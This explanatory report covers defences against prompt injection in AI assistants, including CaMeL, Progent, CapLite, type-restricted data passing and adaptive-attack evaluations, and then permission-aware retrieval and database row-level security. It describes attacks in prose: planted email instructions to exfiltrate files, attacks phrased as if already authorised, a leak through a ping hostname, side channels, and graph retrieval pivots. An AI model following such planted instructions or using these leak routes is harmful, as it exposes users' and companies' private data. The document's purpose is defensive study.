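Gray Swan's benchmark uses attacks that people wrote in earlier competitions. Allowing 15 attempts makes the test harder, but attackers didn't necessarily revise their attacks after seeing Astra resist them. He et al. measured how much such revision matters. They tested Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, on AgentDojo without a defence and with each of seven defences, including spotlighting, sandwiching, PIGuard and Meta-SecAlign. For each setup, they recorded the most successful of the benchmark's fixed attacks and the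 most successful of six adaptive attacks.

On average, the most successful fixed attack worked 21.7% of the time and the most successful adaptive attack 41.8%. The gap was smaller on Llama 3.1 8B, at 11.5 percentage points. Adaptive attacks succeeded up to 50% of the time against a group of defences that included some of those that looked best against fixed attacks, such as PIGuard and Meta-SecAlign.

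Part of the gap may come from the choice of cases. He et al. ran the fixed attacks on 420 cases, but adaptive attacks are expensive, so they ran those on only 40 cases from what they call a "vulnerable subset". Fixed attacks might also have succeeded more often on those 40. The sample is also small enough that a rate of 50% has a margin of error of about 15 points either way. To isolate the effect of adaptation, the researchers would have to run both kinds of attack on the same cases.

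He and colleagues explain the gap convincingly, even if its size is uncertain. The defences they tested check whether a text looks or behaves like an injection, and an attacker can reword the text without changing the attack's goal.

The paper's own defence, RETA, instead trains the model to reason, after each tool result, about whether its next action follows from the user's request, which the attacker can't rewrite. During training, a simulated attacker earns extra reward for finding kinds of attack that earlier examples don't cover. In the paper's tests on two small models, every adaptive attack succeeded less than 10% of the time, and the averages were 2.92% and 3.75%. This is a large improvement, but an attacker may still find an approach that neither the training nor the tests included.

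Larger studies have reached similar conclusions. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) found that adaptive attacks could defeat twelve published defences, many of which had near-zero attack success rates in their original evaluations. Kurakin and colleagues found that a sufficiently capable automated attacker could reliably make models follow planted instructions, even models that had seemed robust on public benchmarks.

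An adaptive test may give the attacker more help than the outsider who emails Ben would have. He and colleagues assume that the attacker can see how the agent behaves after each attempt. The outsider sees nothing unless the assistant sends something back, and so can't easily learn from a failure. But the outsider could rent the same model, build a similar assistant and practise on it, as GPT-Red did with the simulated vending machine. A company whose assistant runs on a popular model should therefore assume that a determined attacker can practise beforehand.

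### How much the improvement is worth

Current models are much harder to attack than those of a year or two ago. One kind of direct injection, which imitates the model's own reasoning, succeeded more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 but succeeds less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol. This progress could prevent incidents at a company that mostly receives mass-produced attacks. The company in the earlier example receives 100 planted instructions a year among a million texts. If these succeeded as often as GPT-Red's indirect attacks did, the company could expect about four successful attacks a year with GPT-5.6 Sol and about one every five years with Astra.

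That estimate doesn't cover an attacker who targets this company and keeps trying. Such an attacker can look for the weakest scenario, perhaps an assistant that operates a computer instead of one that only summarises mail, and concentrate on it. The rate for that scenario then matters more than the average, and the company probably doesn't know that rate.

Willison (2026) discussed a public challenge in which about 6,000 injection attempts failed. He agreed that developers' training seems to make these attacks much harder, but warned that the failures don't guarantee anything against someone with a more sophisticated approach. Similar attackers might also succeed if they keep trying. With no successes in 6,000 independent attempts, the true success rate could still be as high as 0.05%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, another 6,000 attempts would have a 95% chance of including at least one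 success.

Schneier thinks that preventing prompt injection in general is impossible, but that developers are getting much better at blocking specific cases. According to The Decoder, OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that the problem may never be fully solved. The test results are consistent with both views, since failure rates fall quickly on known kinds of attack and rise again when the attacker improves.

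Willison still advises against deploying a system in which an injection could cause irreversible damage. If a planted instruction makes Ben's assistant leave an important email out of his summary, he can find the email later and correct the mistake. But nobody can get the salary file back once the assistant has sent it to the outsider, so the company needs a control on outgoing mail that works even when the model follows a planted instruction.

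## Can the software around a model stop untrusted text from choosing its actions?

Some designs assume that an attacker will sometimes fool the model, and use ordinary software to limit what happens next. They give up some flexibility, because an agent that can take on any task it comes across can also take on an attacker's. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, discusses a paper by researchers from IBM, Google, Microsoft and elsewhere. Its designs deliberately stop agents from solving arbitrary tasks.

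### Two models and a controller

Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed splitting the assistant in two. A privileged model receives the user's request and can call tools, but never sees untrusted content. A quarantined model reads the untrusted content and has no tools. A controller, which is ordinary software, holds the content in named variables. If Ben asks for a summary of his latest email, the process looks like this:

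1. The privileged model asks the controller to fetch the email, and the controller stores it as `$VAR1`.
2. The privileged model asks for a summary of `$VAR1`. The controller gives the email's text to the quarantined model and stores the answer as `$VAR2`.
3. The privileged model tells the controller to show `$VAR2` to Ben.

The privileged model sees only the variables' names. If the email contains an order to send out the salary file, the quarantined model may try to follow the order, but it can only produce a strange summary. Willison's one exception to the separation lets the quarantined model pass on a choice from a fixed list of categories, because the controller can check that the answer is exactly one of them.

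Willison called his own solution "pretty bad". It makes an assistant harder to build and less pleasant to use, and a single bug that lets untrusted text reach the privileged model undoes the protection. Even without such a bug, the summary can do harm, for instance by persuading Ben to paste private data into an attacker's website.

In 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind pointed out another gap in the pattern. Suppose Ben tells the assistant to "send the report to the address in this email". The privileged model can plan this correctly, but the quarantined model has to find the address. An instruction planted in the email can make it return the attacker's address instead, so the assistant follows the correct plan but sends the report to the attacker.

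### CaMeL: the request becomes a program

Google DeepMind's design, CaMeL, keeps the two models and adds a record of where every value came from. The privileged model turns the user's request into a program in a restricted form of Python, which a custom interpreter runs (Willison, 2025, *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*). The interpreter attaches "capabilities" to each value. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes these as lists of the value's sources and of the people who may read it.

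For Ben's request, the privileged model sees his words and the descriptions of the tools, but not the email. It might write this:

```
email = get_open_email()
address = ask_quarantined_model("Find the address for the report", email, type=EmailAddress)
report = get_file("March report")
send_email(to=address, attachment=report)
```

The interpreter runs the program one line at a time:

1. It fetches the email and records that the text came from an outside sender.
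2. It gives the email to the quarantined model, which has to return something in the form of an email address. Because the address comes from the email, it gets the same untrusted source.
3. It fetches the report and records that it is a company file, which, let's say, only finance staff and the auditors may read.
4. Before it sends anything, it runs the policy for `send_email`. This is a Python function that receives the tool call, the arguments and their capabilities, and returns "allow" or "deny" with a reason.

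The policy could allow the message if the recipient is a known address that belongs to one of the report's permitted readers. For any other address, it could have the assistant ask Ben first.

A planted instruction in the email can't add a line to this program, so the assistant never opens the salary file. But the attacker can still choose the value of `address`. The address Ben meant and one the attacker forged would both be recorded as coming from the email, so the policy can't distinguish them by source. Unless the company already knows the address, Ben has to decide.

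The outcome then depends on Ben's attention. The DeepMind researchers acknowledge the problem of user fatigue, in which people who see too many approval requests start approving all of them. Willison adds that even experts make mistakes, citing the security researcher Troy Hunt, who fell for a phishing attack while jet-lagged. A policy that automatically approves known recipients means fewer requests, but someone at the company has to write it and keep it up to date.

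In the published results summarised by Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84% for the undefended agent, and no attack of the kind it is meant to stop succeeded. It used about 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens. CaMeL doesn't try to prevent misleading summaries, and its designers demonstrated two side channels, which are indirect ways for information to escape. In one, the attacker triggers an error that stops the program only if a secret has a certain value, so anyone who can see whether the program stopped learns something about the secret.

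The choice of Python has drawn criticism too. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) objects that even a restricted version keeps features, such as exceptions, that make a program hard to check in advance, and recommends a purpose-built language with bounded loops and simple conditions. CaMeLoT, an extension of CaMeL, shows that software can check quite a lot of the existing language before any tool runs. It converts the program into a finite-state machine, a map of every point the program can reach, and a model checker then tests rules on every path through it. One rule could be:

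*AG*(call_send_email ⇒ recipient_trusted)

*AG* means "in every state on every path", so the rule requires every email to have a trusted recipient. CaMeLoT assigns each value the least trusted source of any value it was made from. Ben's program would therefore break the rule, and the software would show the failing path to the privileged model so it could try to write a better program.

This avoids running a long task that the policy will block at the last step. It also allows rules about the whole task, such as requiring the agent to eventually close every incident ticket it opens. CaMeL can't easily express such rules because it checks one call at a time. But the address in the email isn't known until the program runs, so Nikolaou and colleagues leave rules about particular values to CaMeL's runtime checks. CaMeLoT also simplifies loops, so it can reject safe programs.

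### Letting only some types of data through

CaMeL's privileged model receives no information from the email, so it can't plan around what the email says. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) widens Willison's exception for fixed categories. Its quarantined agent may pass on whole numbers, decimals, yes/no answers and choices from a list that the developer has vetted. A date can pass as a choice among preset time slots. None of these can contain an instruction written by the attacker. The design also limits the length of any list the agent passes on, because a long series of numbers could encode text.

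They built three agents this way:

- A shopping agent's quarantined part reads each product review and returns two scores from 0 to 10, for how strongly the review supports the product and how relevant it is. The privileged part sees the median scores and the number of reviews.
- A scheduling agent's quarantined part turns the other person's emails into a list of time slots.
- A bug-fixing agent's quarantined part reads the bug report and returns the type of bug, the numbers of the relevant files and the line numbers. A planner that hasn't seen the report proposes three fixes, and a quarantined judge that has seen it returns the number of the best one.

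| Agent | Model | Utility, undefended | Utility, defended | Attack success, undefended | Attack success, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | GPT-4o | 21.8% | 22.4% | 31.7% | 0% |
| Scheduling | GPT-4o | 90.0% | 91.0% | 63.0% | 0% |
| Bug fixing | GPT-5.2 | 68.3% | 45.0% | 98.9% | 0% |

The first two agents lost nothing, because a few scores or time slots contain nearly everything they need. The bug-fixing agent lost a third of its successes. Jacob and colleagues attribute this to how much the written explanation matters in a real bug report, and they needed considerable testing to find fields that worked this well. Red Hat, a software company, similarly complains in its post *Beyond guardrails* (2026) that developers have to design the fields for each application, so a platform can't simply provide this protection to everyone.

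The zeros in the last column cover only planted instructions. An attacker can no longer choose a completely different action, but can still lie within the permitted types. As with agent data injection, the lie contains no instruction to detect. A hundred fake reviews can shift a median that one would barely move, and a false bug report can send the agent to the wrong files. Jacob and colleagues don't count this as prompt injection, although they accept that it can make the agent less useful.

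Developers also need to track where the blocked text ends up. The scheduling agent's privileged part never reads the other person's description of the meeting, but it copies that description into the user's calendar, which it can read. Unless the software keeps treating the calendar entry as untrusted, an instruction planted in the description could reach the privileged part the next time it schedules a meeting.

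### Progent: rules for each tool call

Companies that already have an agent may not want to rebuild it around two models. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes software that sits between an existing agent and its tools. The agent's model still reads everything, but the software checks every tool call against a list of rules. Each rule names a tool and sets conditions on its arguments, such as "allow Slack messages to this person". The software blocks any call that matches no rule.

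A language model writes the rules for each task and proposes changes as the agent learns more. Shi and colleagues give an example in which a user asks the agent to do what a to-do list in an email says:

1. The first policy allows only a search for that email.
2. The list asks for a summary of recent emails on the user's Slack account. The model proposes rules for three more tools. This expands what the agent may do, so it needs approval.
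3. The agent looks up the user's Slack name. The model proposes to limit Slack messages to that name, and Progent applies this change automatically, because it only removes permissions.
4. One of the recent emails contains an order to forward the inbox to an attacker. If the order fools the model, it proposes a rule that allows the message. This is another expansion, and the approver can refuse it.

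An SMT solver, a program that settles logical questions by exact rules, decides whether a change is an expansion, so an attacker who fools the model can't gain a permission without approval. But the approver has to judge the requests in steps 2 and 4, which both come from the text of an email. A company using Progent can have a person decide on each expansion, or it can refuse them all or approve them all. Approving them all removes the protection.

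Shi and colleagues report that 39.9% of attacks on AgentDojo succeeded without Progent and 1.0% with it. On ASB, another benchmark for agents, the rates were 70.3% and 3.9%. They found that the agents kept their utility on both benchmarks. They also report that only 6% of policy updates on AgentDojo needed approval.

For Ben's report, Progent raises much the same question as CaMeL. The first policy can't include the recipient's address, because it is in an email that the agent hasn't read yet. After the agent reads the email, the model has to propose a rule for that address, and someone has to approve the rule.

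*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) points out that Progent doesn't protect the agent's text answers and that people make mistakes when they write rules by hand. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes such a mistake in Claude Code, which asked for approval before running many commands that could send data to unknown places, but not before running `ping`, which checks whether another computer is reachable. An attacker could put stolen data into the name of the computer to ping, and looking up that name sent the data out.

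### An outside test of Progent

In June 2026, Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent with an adaptive attack. They object that researchers have judged most defences outside the model by fixed attacks, as they once did with defences inside it. Progent's developers had already tried adaptive attacks, using GPT-4o to write the policies. The new test used Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, as both the agent and the policy writer. The attack described the attacker's action as a necessary step that the user had already authorised, to try to get the model to add a rule allowing it.

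| | No defence | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success, banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Attack success, workplace chat | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Attack success, office | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Attack success, average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |
| Tasks completed under attack, average | 45.2% | 27.1% | 25.8% |

The adaptive attack did worse than the standard one. Narisetty and colleagues suspect that its mild wording made the agent less likely to obey, so the low figure may reflect a weak attack as much as a strong defence. They didn't try an attack that uses only calls the policy already allows, the obvious way around a system of rules. The test covered only eight user tasks in each setting. The paper hasn't been peer reviewed, and the researchers work for a company that builds security tools of this kind.

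Progent's drawbacks are clearer. It needed about 15 times as many model calls per task. In the office setting, it roughly halved the share of tasks this model completed, from 56.3% to 28.5%, with no measurable gain in security, because no attack had succeeded even without a defence.

### CapLite: taking the rules away from the model

CaMeL and Progent both enforce a program or policy that a model writes. Xu, Liu and Nakayama (*CapLite*, November 2026) tested whether small models can write these well enough. They ran 15 open-weight models on AgentDojo, 13 of them with 1.7 to 12 billion parameters, and used the same model for every role in a defence. They tested each defence on 929 attacked cases per model, or 13,935 in total.

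| Defence | Successful attacks | Models with at least one | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed, under attack | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,322 | 15 of 15 | 59.4% | 50.2% | 28,000 |
| Progent | 676 | 14 of 15 | 43.8% | 40.6% | 63,400 |
| CaMeL | 20 | 3 of 15 | 24.9% | 27.2% | 93,700 |
| CapLite | 0 | 0 of 15 | 28.1% | 29.0% | 17,100 |

Two related defences, IPIGuard and DRIFT, also let attacks through on most of the models. A bad policy can permit an attack, whereas a bad program usually just fails to run. On eight models, CaMeL was left without a runnable program in more than 15% of cases. The share was highest on Granite-4.2-8B, at 68%, because the model returned no code in those cases. CaMeL asks for repairs up to ten times, which helps explain its token count.

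Larger models in this range were no safer with Progent. In the Qwen3 family, the attack success rate rose from 3.0% for the smallest model to 14.2% for the largest, probably because the larger models were more likely to follow planted instructions. But the largest model in the study had 35 billion parameters, so the result may not hold for leading commercial models. Progent's developers got much better results with large hosted models.

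CapLite, the alternative that Xu and colleagues propose, derives its policy from the descriptions of the tools by fixed rules. It treats "search" and "read" as reading, and "send" and "pay" as writing, meaning that the call changes or sends something. It then works in four steps:

1. The model sees only the user's request and the tool descriptions, and proposes up to ten calls. It can leave an argument blank if it needs to look up the value, but nothing can add a write call after this point.
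2. The model looks things up with tools that only read.
3. Code extracts possible values for each blank from the results. The model picks one from this list, and can't write a value itself.
4. Before each write, code checks every argument that determines whom or what the call affects, such as a recipient, an amount or a file. The exact value must appear in the user's request. If it doesn't, CapLite asks the user.

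Xu and colleagues removed parts of the design to see which mattered. On eight of the models, 106 of 7,432 attacks succeeded without the final check, and 53 succeeded when the model could add writes after reading tool results.

Ben's report shows a drawback of this strictness. His request mentions "the address in this email" but not the address itself, so CapLite has to ask him for it. The benchmark provided no answers to such questions and counted those tasks as failures, but they made up only 8–12% of CapLite's failures on ordinary tasks. Bad planning caused far more. The model often left out a write that the task needed, and a plan of fixed calls can't repeat a step for each item found.

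CapLite used 18% as many tokens as CaMeL and fewer than the undefended agent, partly because it did less. For each task completed under attack, the undefended agent used about 56,000 tokens, CapLite about 59,000, Progent about 156,000 and CaMeL about 344,000. CapLite therefore uses few tokens for a defence of this kind, but it completes fewer than a third of its tasks, which leaves a lot of work for people.

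An attacker can still influence anything that CapLite doesn't check against the request, such as the time of a meeting, the body of a message or the final answer. In one of AgentDojo's attacks, the attacker's only goal is to get a particular sentence into the answer. Xu and colleagues left this attack out of their count of successful attacks because CapLite isn't designed to stop it.

### Secure compared with what?

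A proof could show that no attack exists against a precise model of an agent, which a benchmark can't do. But the proof needs a definition of security that a useful agent can meet. One classical definition, noninterference, requires that nothing the attacker receives depends on the user's private data. This would rule out an assistant that answers anyone's meeting request with the user's free times, even if the user told it to.

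Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, published in November, compares the agent with a reference agent instead. The reference agent follows the same plan under the same software checks, but its model never obeys untrusted text. Let *s* and *s*′ be two possible values of the private data. In simplified form, the agent is secure if it meets this condition:

- If some email lets the attacker tell *s* from *s*′ by watching the real agent's messages, then some email also lets the attacker tell them apart by watching the reference agent's messages.

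Suppose an attacker writes an email telling Ben's assistant to send Ben's calendar, and the assistant obeys. The definition doesn't count this as a leak, because the attacker could have got the same calendar by asking for a meeting. If the email also made the assistant include a password reset code, that would be a leak, because the reference agent never sends those codes.

Dongol proves that a simple defence called a "fence" satisfies the definition. Before the agent first reads untrusted text, the software must permanently withdraw every tool that a planted instruction could call. The computer-checked proof assumes that each planted instruction triggers a single call and that secrets don't affect when the model follows these instructions. It covers an attacker who sees the content and order of messages but not their timing. If the software withdraws the tools just after the email arrives,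 a planted instruction can first make the agent send out data it remembers from an earlier session.

Ben's Monday summary would work under such a restriction, because the assistant doesn't need to send anything after it reads his mail. Sending the report wouldn't work, because the assistant has to read the email first to find the address.

Dongol's examples also show that an approval should cover the exact recipient and text. If Ben approves only "one reply", a planted instruction can use up that approval by sending private data, and the software then blocks his real reply. If he approves the recipient and text, an injected call can send only what he approved, though its timing may still reveal something.

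The definition doesn't measure usefulness, so software that blocks every call satisfies it. It covers leaks but not other harmful actions, such as an unauthorised payment. It also requires a plan made before the agent reads anything, which excludes agents that choose each step as they go.

It wouldn't help Ben with his report either. If the outsider writes the email and puts his own address in it, the reference agent also sends him the report, unless the policy stops it. The real agent therefore leaks nothing more than the reference agent does. The definition measures what an injection adds, and Ben's request had already let the email's sender choose the recipient.

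### When the email decides the next step

Ben might say, "If this email is a meeting request, add the meeting to my calendar." A fixed program can handle this if it includes both outcomes. The quarantined model returns yes or no and a time slot, and the program either adds the meeting or stops. An attacker can choose between these outcomes but can't add another, so the worst result is an unwanted meeting. This approach works whenever Ben or the developers can list the possible next steps in advance and would accept any of them.

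The year-end checklist is harder, because its steps are the task and the privileged model can't read them. Developers could list the operations a checklist may contain and have the quarantined model match each line to one of them. The assistant could then do routine work, but it would fail on any step the developers hadn't expected. Progent could instead expand the policy as the assistant works through the list, with Ben approving each expansion. CapLite would not add any writes to its original plan.

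Narisetty and colleagues call such tasks the deepest open problem for these defences, since nobody has a principled account of which ones developers can secure. The usual answer is to ask the user, but an attacker can deceive the user too. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues that software should formally verify the policies a model writes for each task. But it concedes that enforcing a policy doesn't show that the policy matches what the user meant, which it treats as an open research problem.

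For a document that the company uses every year, Ben's manager could read the checklist and approve it once before the work begins, and the software could run it only if nobody has changed it since. Ben would then have fewer questions to answer. This wouldn't work for a new email from a stranger, because nobody can approve its contents before it arrives.

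## How is a chatbot limited to the documents and records its user may see?

Ana, the analyst without payroll clearance, asks the assistant what the regional managers earn. The assistant can't reveal a salary file that never enters its input, so the software that searches the company's files and databases has to keep that file out.

### Ana's question, step by step

A search system that respects permissions could handle her question like this:

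1. Ana signs in. The company's login service checks who she is and issues a token, a signed digital record that names her and expires after a set time.
2. The chatbot sends her question and the token to the search service, which verifies the signature and looks up her roles, "employee" and "analyst".
3. The search service works out which documents she may read. Under role-based rules, as Zhong, Lentz and colleagues (2025), in *HoneyBee*, define them, these are all the documents open to at least one of her roles.
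4. It ranks the passages in those documents by how closely they match her question in meaning. Mu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, describe a further stage in which another model reorders the best candidates more finely.
5. It fetches the text of the top few passages, and the chatbot pastes them into the prompt beside her question.

Step 3 removes the salary file. The model might receive a page on pay grades and an old job advert, and it answers from those or replies that it found nothing about managers' pay. The check has to come before the chatbot builds the prompt, because once the figures are in the prompt, keeping them from Ana would depend on the model's own judgement.

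### Whose rights does the search use?

In the company's original setup, the search ran under a service account that could read everything. The chatbot's own code therefore had to limit what Ana could see, and developers had to repeat that check in every feature that searches. A feature that lacks the check can return any file in the company. When the search runs with Ana's rights instead, a feature that fails to send her token gets no results. This mistake exposes no files, and developers notice it quickly.

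Building the index still requires an account that can read every document. The company can reserve that account for indexing, so that no user's question runs with its permissions.

Developers sometimes compromise by letting the chatbot log in under its own account and note that the request is for Ana. The search service can then filter by her name, but it has to trust the chatbot. A bug that attaches Ben's name to her request would give her access to the salary files. With tokens, the chatbot can't simply write in another name, because only the login service can sign a token for Ben.

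Scheduled jobs need a different arrangement because they have no signed-in user. For a report that runs every Sunday night, it is safer to create a role that can open only the files the report uses than to take the easy choice of a powerful service account.

Even the user's own access rights can be broader than a task needs. Ben is allowed to open salary files, but the assistant doesn't need them to answer his question about the office move. Under least privilege, it would answer without using his payroll role, so an instruction planted in a search result couldn't make it open the salary files.

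### Filtering before or after the search

The simplest way to add permissions to an existing search is to filter its results. The search finds the 20 closest passages in the whole company, and the software removes those Ana may not read. Suppose she may read 5% of the documents, and her permissions are unrelated to relevance. On average, 20 × 0.05 = 1 passage remains. Nothing leaks, but there is a 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, chance that the assistant finds nothing, even if a useful passage that Ana may read was in 21st place.

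The software can compensate by fetching more results. Han, Chakraborty and Mehrotra (2026), in *Don't Stir the Pot! Authorized Vector Data Retrieval via Access-Aware Indexing*, calculate how many with an inflation factor:

λ = passages in the index ÷ passages in it that the user may read, rounded up

For Ana, λ is 20, so the search has to return 100 passages to leave an average of five for the model. Under the same assumptions, fewer than five of the 100 would be readable about 44% of the time. To be 95% sure of at least five, the search would have to return about 180.

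Fetching more results also makes each search slower. In Han and colleagues' model, the cost of a search is:

cost = *a* log *n* + *be* + *c*

Here *n* is the number of passages in the index, and *e* is the number of candidates the search keeps while it runs. The constants *a*, *b* and *c* come from timing real searches. Normally *e* is five to ten times the number of results wanted, and filtering afterwards multiplies it by λ. For five results, *e* might rise from 50 to 1,000. The other two terms stay the same, so the search takes somewhat less than 20 times as long.

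In a real company, permission and relevance are related. Most of Ana's questions concern her own team's work, and she can read her team's files, so far more than 5% of the closest passages pass the filter. For her salary question, the closest passages come from payroll, and she can read almost none of them. The assistant shouldn't report how many passages the filter removed, because she could infer from the number that files on the subject exist.

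Filtering *before* the search avoids the wasted effort, since the search only considers passages that Ana may read. However, a popular kind of index for fast search links each passage to others with similar embeddings, and the search follows these links towards passages similar to the question. If it skips forbidden passages, it may lose the only path to a permitted one. Han and colleagues describe two existing fixes. Filtered-DiskANN adds links that help the search stay near passages with the right label, while ACORN gives each passage a longer list of neighbours. If Ana may read only a small number of passages, the software can compare her question with each of them instead of following links, which is faster at that size and misses nothing.

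The company could also build a separate index for each role. Searches would then be fast and need no filter, but a passage open to 30 roles would need 30 copies. In Zhong and colleagues' experiments, one index per role took 27 times as much storage as a single shared index. Building one for every user, or for every combination of roles, could increase storage more than fiftyfold again but make searches less than twice as fast.

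| Design | Storage | Chance of missing permitted passages | When a role loses access to a file |
|---|---|---|---|
| One index, filter afterwards | One copy | High for users who may read little | Update the file's permissions |
| One index, filter before | One copy, sometimes with extra links | Depends on the index | Update the file's permissions, and perhaps the links |
| One index per role | 27 times as much in one test | None due to filtering | Remove the file's passages from that role's index |

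Intermediate designs store some passages more than once. Zhong and colleagues' HoneyBee system divides the documents into overlapping groups that suit the company's roles. It answered queries up to six times as fast as filtering the results after the search, and used 1.4 times the storage.

Han and colleagues go further by sorting passages into blocks according to the exact set of roles that may read them. Within a storage budget, their software then copies blocks to keep forbidden passages out of a role's index, or merges them to avoid using extra space, which can let forbidden passages in. A search starts with the indexes that contain only permitted passages. It then searches a mixed index more widely only if that index might hold a closer match. In the researchers' own tests, the version that is quicker to set up answered queries 8 to 33 times as fast as HoneyBee.

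Han and colleagues find that searching one shared index and then filtering the results is more efficient for users who may read most of the collection. A user with access to 80% of the documents keeps 16 of 20 results on average. A company could therefore keep general documents in a shared index and payroll documents in a separate one.

### Where permissions get lost

Researchers have paid little attention to access control in these systems. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews 135 works, but its section on access control names only two that check a user's authorisation, one a proof of concept for patient records and the other about search through graphs. *SoK* (Bodea, Meisenbacher and colleagues, 2026), a review of 72 papers on privacy in RAG, rates protective measures from 0 to 1 relative to each other, and gives access control 0.65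 for relevance but only 0.17 for maturity. Many access control failures are nevertheless easy to predict from how the software works.

A chatbot can show users documents they are no longer allowed to see if it relies on outdated permissions. An index usually keeps its own copy of each document's permissions so that it can filter quickly. If the software refreshes this copy at midnight and a manager removes Ana from a folder at nine in the morning, the assistant can quote the folder's files to her until midnight. A sign-in token can cause the same problem. If Ben's token lists his roles and lasts all day, he keeps his payroll access for hours after he changes department.

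Zhong and colleagues note that role definitions tend to stay the same, while the people who hold the roles change often. Looking up Ben's roles for every question, instead of trusting a list made at sign-in, would therefore remove much of the risk. The software can also check the few top-ranked passages against the original file store just before it builds the prompt. This check blocks a file that Ana lost access to this morning. A file she gained access to this morning may still be missing from her results until midnight, which is inconvenient but doesn't expose any data.

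Companies set permissions on documents, but the search returns passages. HoneyBee assigns permissions by document, and one document can supply many embeddings. Each passage therefore needs a link to its document or a copy of the document's access list. If an import script drops this information, the software should withhold the passage, because treating a missing list as "open to everyone" would let a small import error expose restricted text.

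Both the embeddings and the stored text they point to need protection. Bodea and colleagues found no work on protecting this text in vector databases. Permissions set on whole documents can't give extra protection to the more sensitive parts of a file. For example, a project report with an appendix of salaries has a single access list, so anyone who may read the report may also read the appendix.

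**Shared caches and memories.** A chatbot may save answers to common questions and reuse them. If Ben asks what the regional managers earn and Ana asks the same question an hour later, a shared cache can give her the answer saved for Ben without any search. Bodea and colleagues warn that answers stored in logs, conversation histories and caches can reach unauthorised users. The company can keep a separate cache for each user. It can also record which documents each answer drew on and check that Ana may see all of them before reusing the answer.

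Even a memory private to one user can retain data that the user is no longer allowed to see. If the assistant remembers salary figures from Ben's conversations, it can repeat them to him after he stops working in payroll and loses access to the files.

**Summaries that mix sources.** Suppose the software writes a summary of each project overnight from ten documents with different access lists. The safe rule is to show the summary only to people who may read all ten, but this can exclude most staff. If each document is open to 80% of staff, independently of the others, only about 11% (0.8¹⁰) may read the summary. The software could instead write a summary when a user asks for one, using only documents that user may read, but it would have to write another for each user with different rights.

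Some graph-based systems routinely create such mixtures by having a model write descriptions of the people and organisations that documents mention, and of the relationships between them. *Exposing Privacy Risks in Graph Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) reports extraction attacks in which the text that leaked word for word came mainly from these descriptions, not from the source documents. In one test on a healthcare collection, 72.8% of the relationships leaked. Restricting access to the original files therefore doesn't protect the information in the generated descriptions.

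### From a permitted passage to a forbidden one

A knowledge graph can also lead the search around a working filter. It links each passage to the people, suppliers, systems and other things that the passage mentions. After the ordinary search finds a few passages, the software follows these links to collect related ones. Suppose Ana asks who is responsible for a sales project:

1. The search finds a project note that she may read. It names one of the regional managers.
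2. The software moves from the note to the manager's entry in the graph. The entry belongs to no single department, because documents from many departments mention him.
3. It then moves from the entry to other passages that name him, including his salary review.

If the software checks permissions only at the start, the review enters the prompt. *Retrieval Pivot Attacks in Hybrid RAG* (Thornton, 2026) calls this a retrieval pivot and compares it to the confused deputy problem. The graph software can read everything and doesn't apply the narrower limits of the user it acts for.

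Thornton built a collection of 1,000 artificial documents belonging to four organisations that share one system. With a permission filter and no graph, none of 350 ordinary questions retrieved a forbidden item. With the graph, 95.4% of the questions retrieved at least one, although nobody had planted anything to cause a leak. On average, about 16 of the 110 items in the model's input were forbidden. Shared employee names were the largest identified cause, but in about half of the leaking searches the path through the graph used a more trivial link, such as a date or an amount of money.

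Thornton also tested two collections of real text. Forbidden items appeared in 69.5% of searches on 50,000 emails from Enron, the bankrupt energy company, and in 8.5% of searches on American companies' annual reports. He attributes the difference to how densely the groups in each collection are connected by shared names.

These rates probably exaggerate the danger. Thornton had to invent the permissions for the real text, and he counted any item from another group as forbidden, even if it was labelled public, as 92% of the Enron emails were. A company-wide announcement from the legal department would therefore count as a leak if it reached a trader. The experiments show that data can leak this way, but not how often a real company would expose something sensitive.

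The fix is to check permissions again on everything the graph adds. Thornton's check keeps an item only if it belongs to the user's organisation and is no more sensitive than the user's clearance allows. Forbidden items fell to zero in all three collections, which is unsurprising because the check removes exactly what the test counts as a leak. The check took less than a millisecond. In practice, it depends on accurate labels, so the company's software, not the person who uploads a file, should assign them.

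The check also removes items that aren't leaks. On the artificial collection, it reduced the model's input from 110 items to 56, although only 16 had counted as leaks. Most of the other removed items were probably the shared entries, which fail the check because they belong to no organisation. Thornton didn't measure whether the answers got worse.

### Databases and generated SQL

The company also keeps salaries in a database. To answer Ana's question from it, the model might write this query:

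`SELECT name, salary FROM staff WHERE job = 'regional manager'`

Row-level security limits which rows of a table each user may see. An administrator attaches a rule to the table once, and the database applies it to every query. For the staff table, the rule could be that payroll staff see every row and everyone else sees only their own. The rule can use the user's roles and permissions stored in other tables. Zhong and colleagues explain that PostgreSQL and SQL Server, two widely used database systems, have row-level security built in.

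If the query runs under Ana's account, it returns nothing, because she isn't a regional manager and can't see anyone else's row. The same query returns the full list for Ben. This restriction doesn't depend on the model having the rule or writing a careful query. If the model leaves out the condition on the job, or follows a planted instruction to fetch the whole table, Ana still gets only her own row.

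This protection doesn't work if the chatbot runs every query under one service account that may see all rows, because the database can't distinguish Ana's queries from Ben's. Developers could tell the model to filter each query by the user's name, but the model might omit the filter, and planted text might cause it to use another name.

Many applications share a few database connections to save time. They can still use row-level security if their own code gives the database the user's name before each query and clears it afterwards. Developers must also make sure generated SQL can't change that name. Otherwise, the model could switch to another user's rights in the middle of a query.

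Row-level security controls which rows a user can see, but it doesn't hide individual columns within them. If Ana may look up a colleague's phone number but not his salary, and both are in the same row, the company needs a separate restriction on the salary column. It should also give the chatbot's queries read-only access unless the task requires changes.

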